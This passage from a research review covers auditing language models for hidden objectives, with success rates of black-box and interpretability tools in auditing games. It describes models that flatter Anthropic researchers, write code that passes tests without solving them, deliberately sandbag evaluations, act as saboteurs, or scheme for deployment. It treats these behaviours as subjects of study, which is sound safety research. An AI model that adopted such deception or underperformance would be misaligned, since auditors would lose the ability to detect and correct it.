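| Messages the model writes in the role of a user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

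The three most successful tools do not require access to the weights. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat, but when the model wrote messages in the role of a user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated different users. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing.

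Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity helped the investigator with some models but not others. For models trained on documents, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was weaker. They made the investigator slightly worse when that training was stronger.

Sometimes the investigator had relevant evidence and failed to use it. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. An interpretability tool found internal features related to programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

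These games test for the learned objective more directly than the reward-inference experiments do, because the investigator has to say what the model does. But naming a behaviour doesn't explain the motive behind it. The investigators also knew there was something to find. A real auditor with ten guesses would have to decide which to believe.

### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Researchers who plant an objective know the right answer, so they can score an audit. But an objective planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, whereas an objective that emerged during broad training might be spread more widely.

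The difference could also go the other way. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately underperform in tests. They point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it. A model that developed the strategy by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning or actively resist attempts to expose it.

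Training methods had a large effect on success rates even among planted behaviours. The average success rate in *AuditBench* was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. No single one of these figures is therefore a sound estimate for unplanted objectives.

False alarms matter too. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' main game, the investigators wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed a sandbagging one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result, in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. However, these saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

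A fairer test would use models whose objectives nobody chose. Mishra and colleagues' multiple-choice models would suit this test because some learned to solve the problems and others learned to pick option A. Auditors could examine each model without seeing any questions on which the two rules give different answers, then predict which rule it had learned. Shuffling the options would show whether the predictions were right. However, this would only test a simple choice between two rules.

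### What interpretability would have to show

A model's weights determine what it would do on every input, including inputs unlike any in training. An auditor who can run a corridor agent with the coin on its left can see which way it goes without using interpretability. Interpretability is more useful when nobody can construct a situation that would distinguish between the possible objectives, or when the agent would recognise that situation as a test.

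The auditor would have to change the agent's internal representation of the coin's position and see what the agent does. Finding that representation would not be enough, because an agent that heads for the end might still keep track of the coin. If shifting the represented coin to the left makes the agent turn left, while shifting the represented end has no effect, then the agent is using the coin's position to choose its direction. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that a goal detector depends on people's prior ideas about goals, because the auditor only has to label positions.

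Such interventions can mislead. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. An intervention may also put the network into a state that would never occur naturally. The auditor should therefore use the proposed explanation to predict how the agent will behave without intervention in new situations, including some where rival explanations predict different behaviour.

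Distinguishing a reward-seeker from a schemer, which wants reward only as a means to deployment, would take a more specific intervention. Suppose an auditor could remove the model's belief that high scores lead to deployment, but not its belief that they earn reward. A reward-seeker should still try to score well, but a schemer should lose its reason to. Finding those two beliefs in a large model and changing only one would be much harder than editing an agent's representation of where a coin is.
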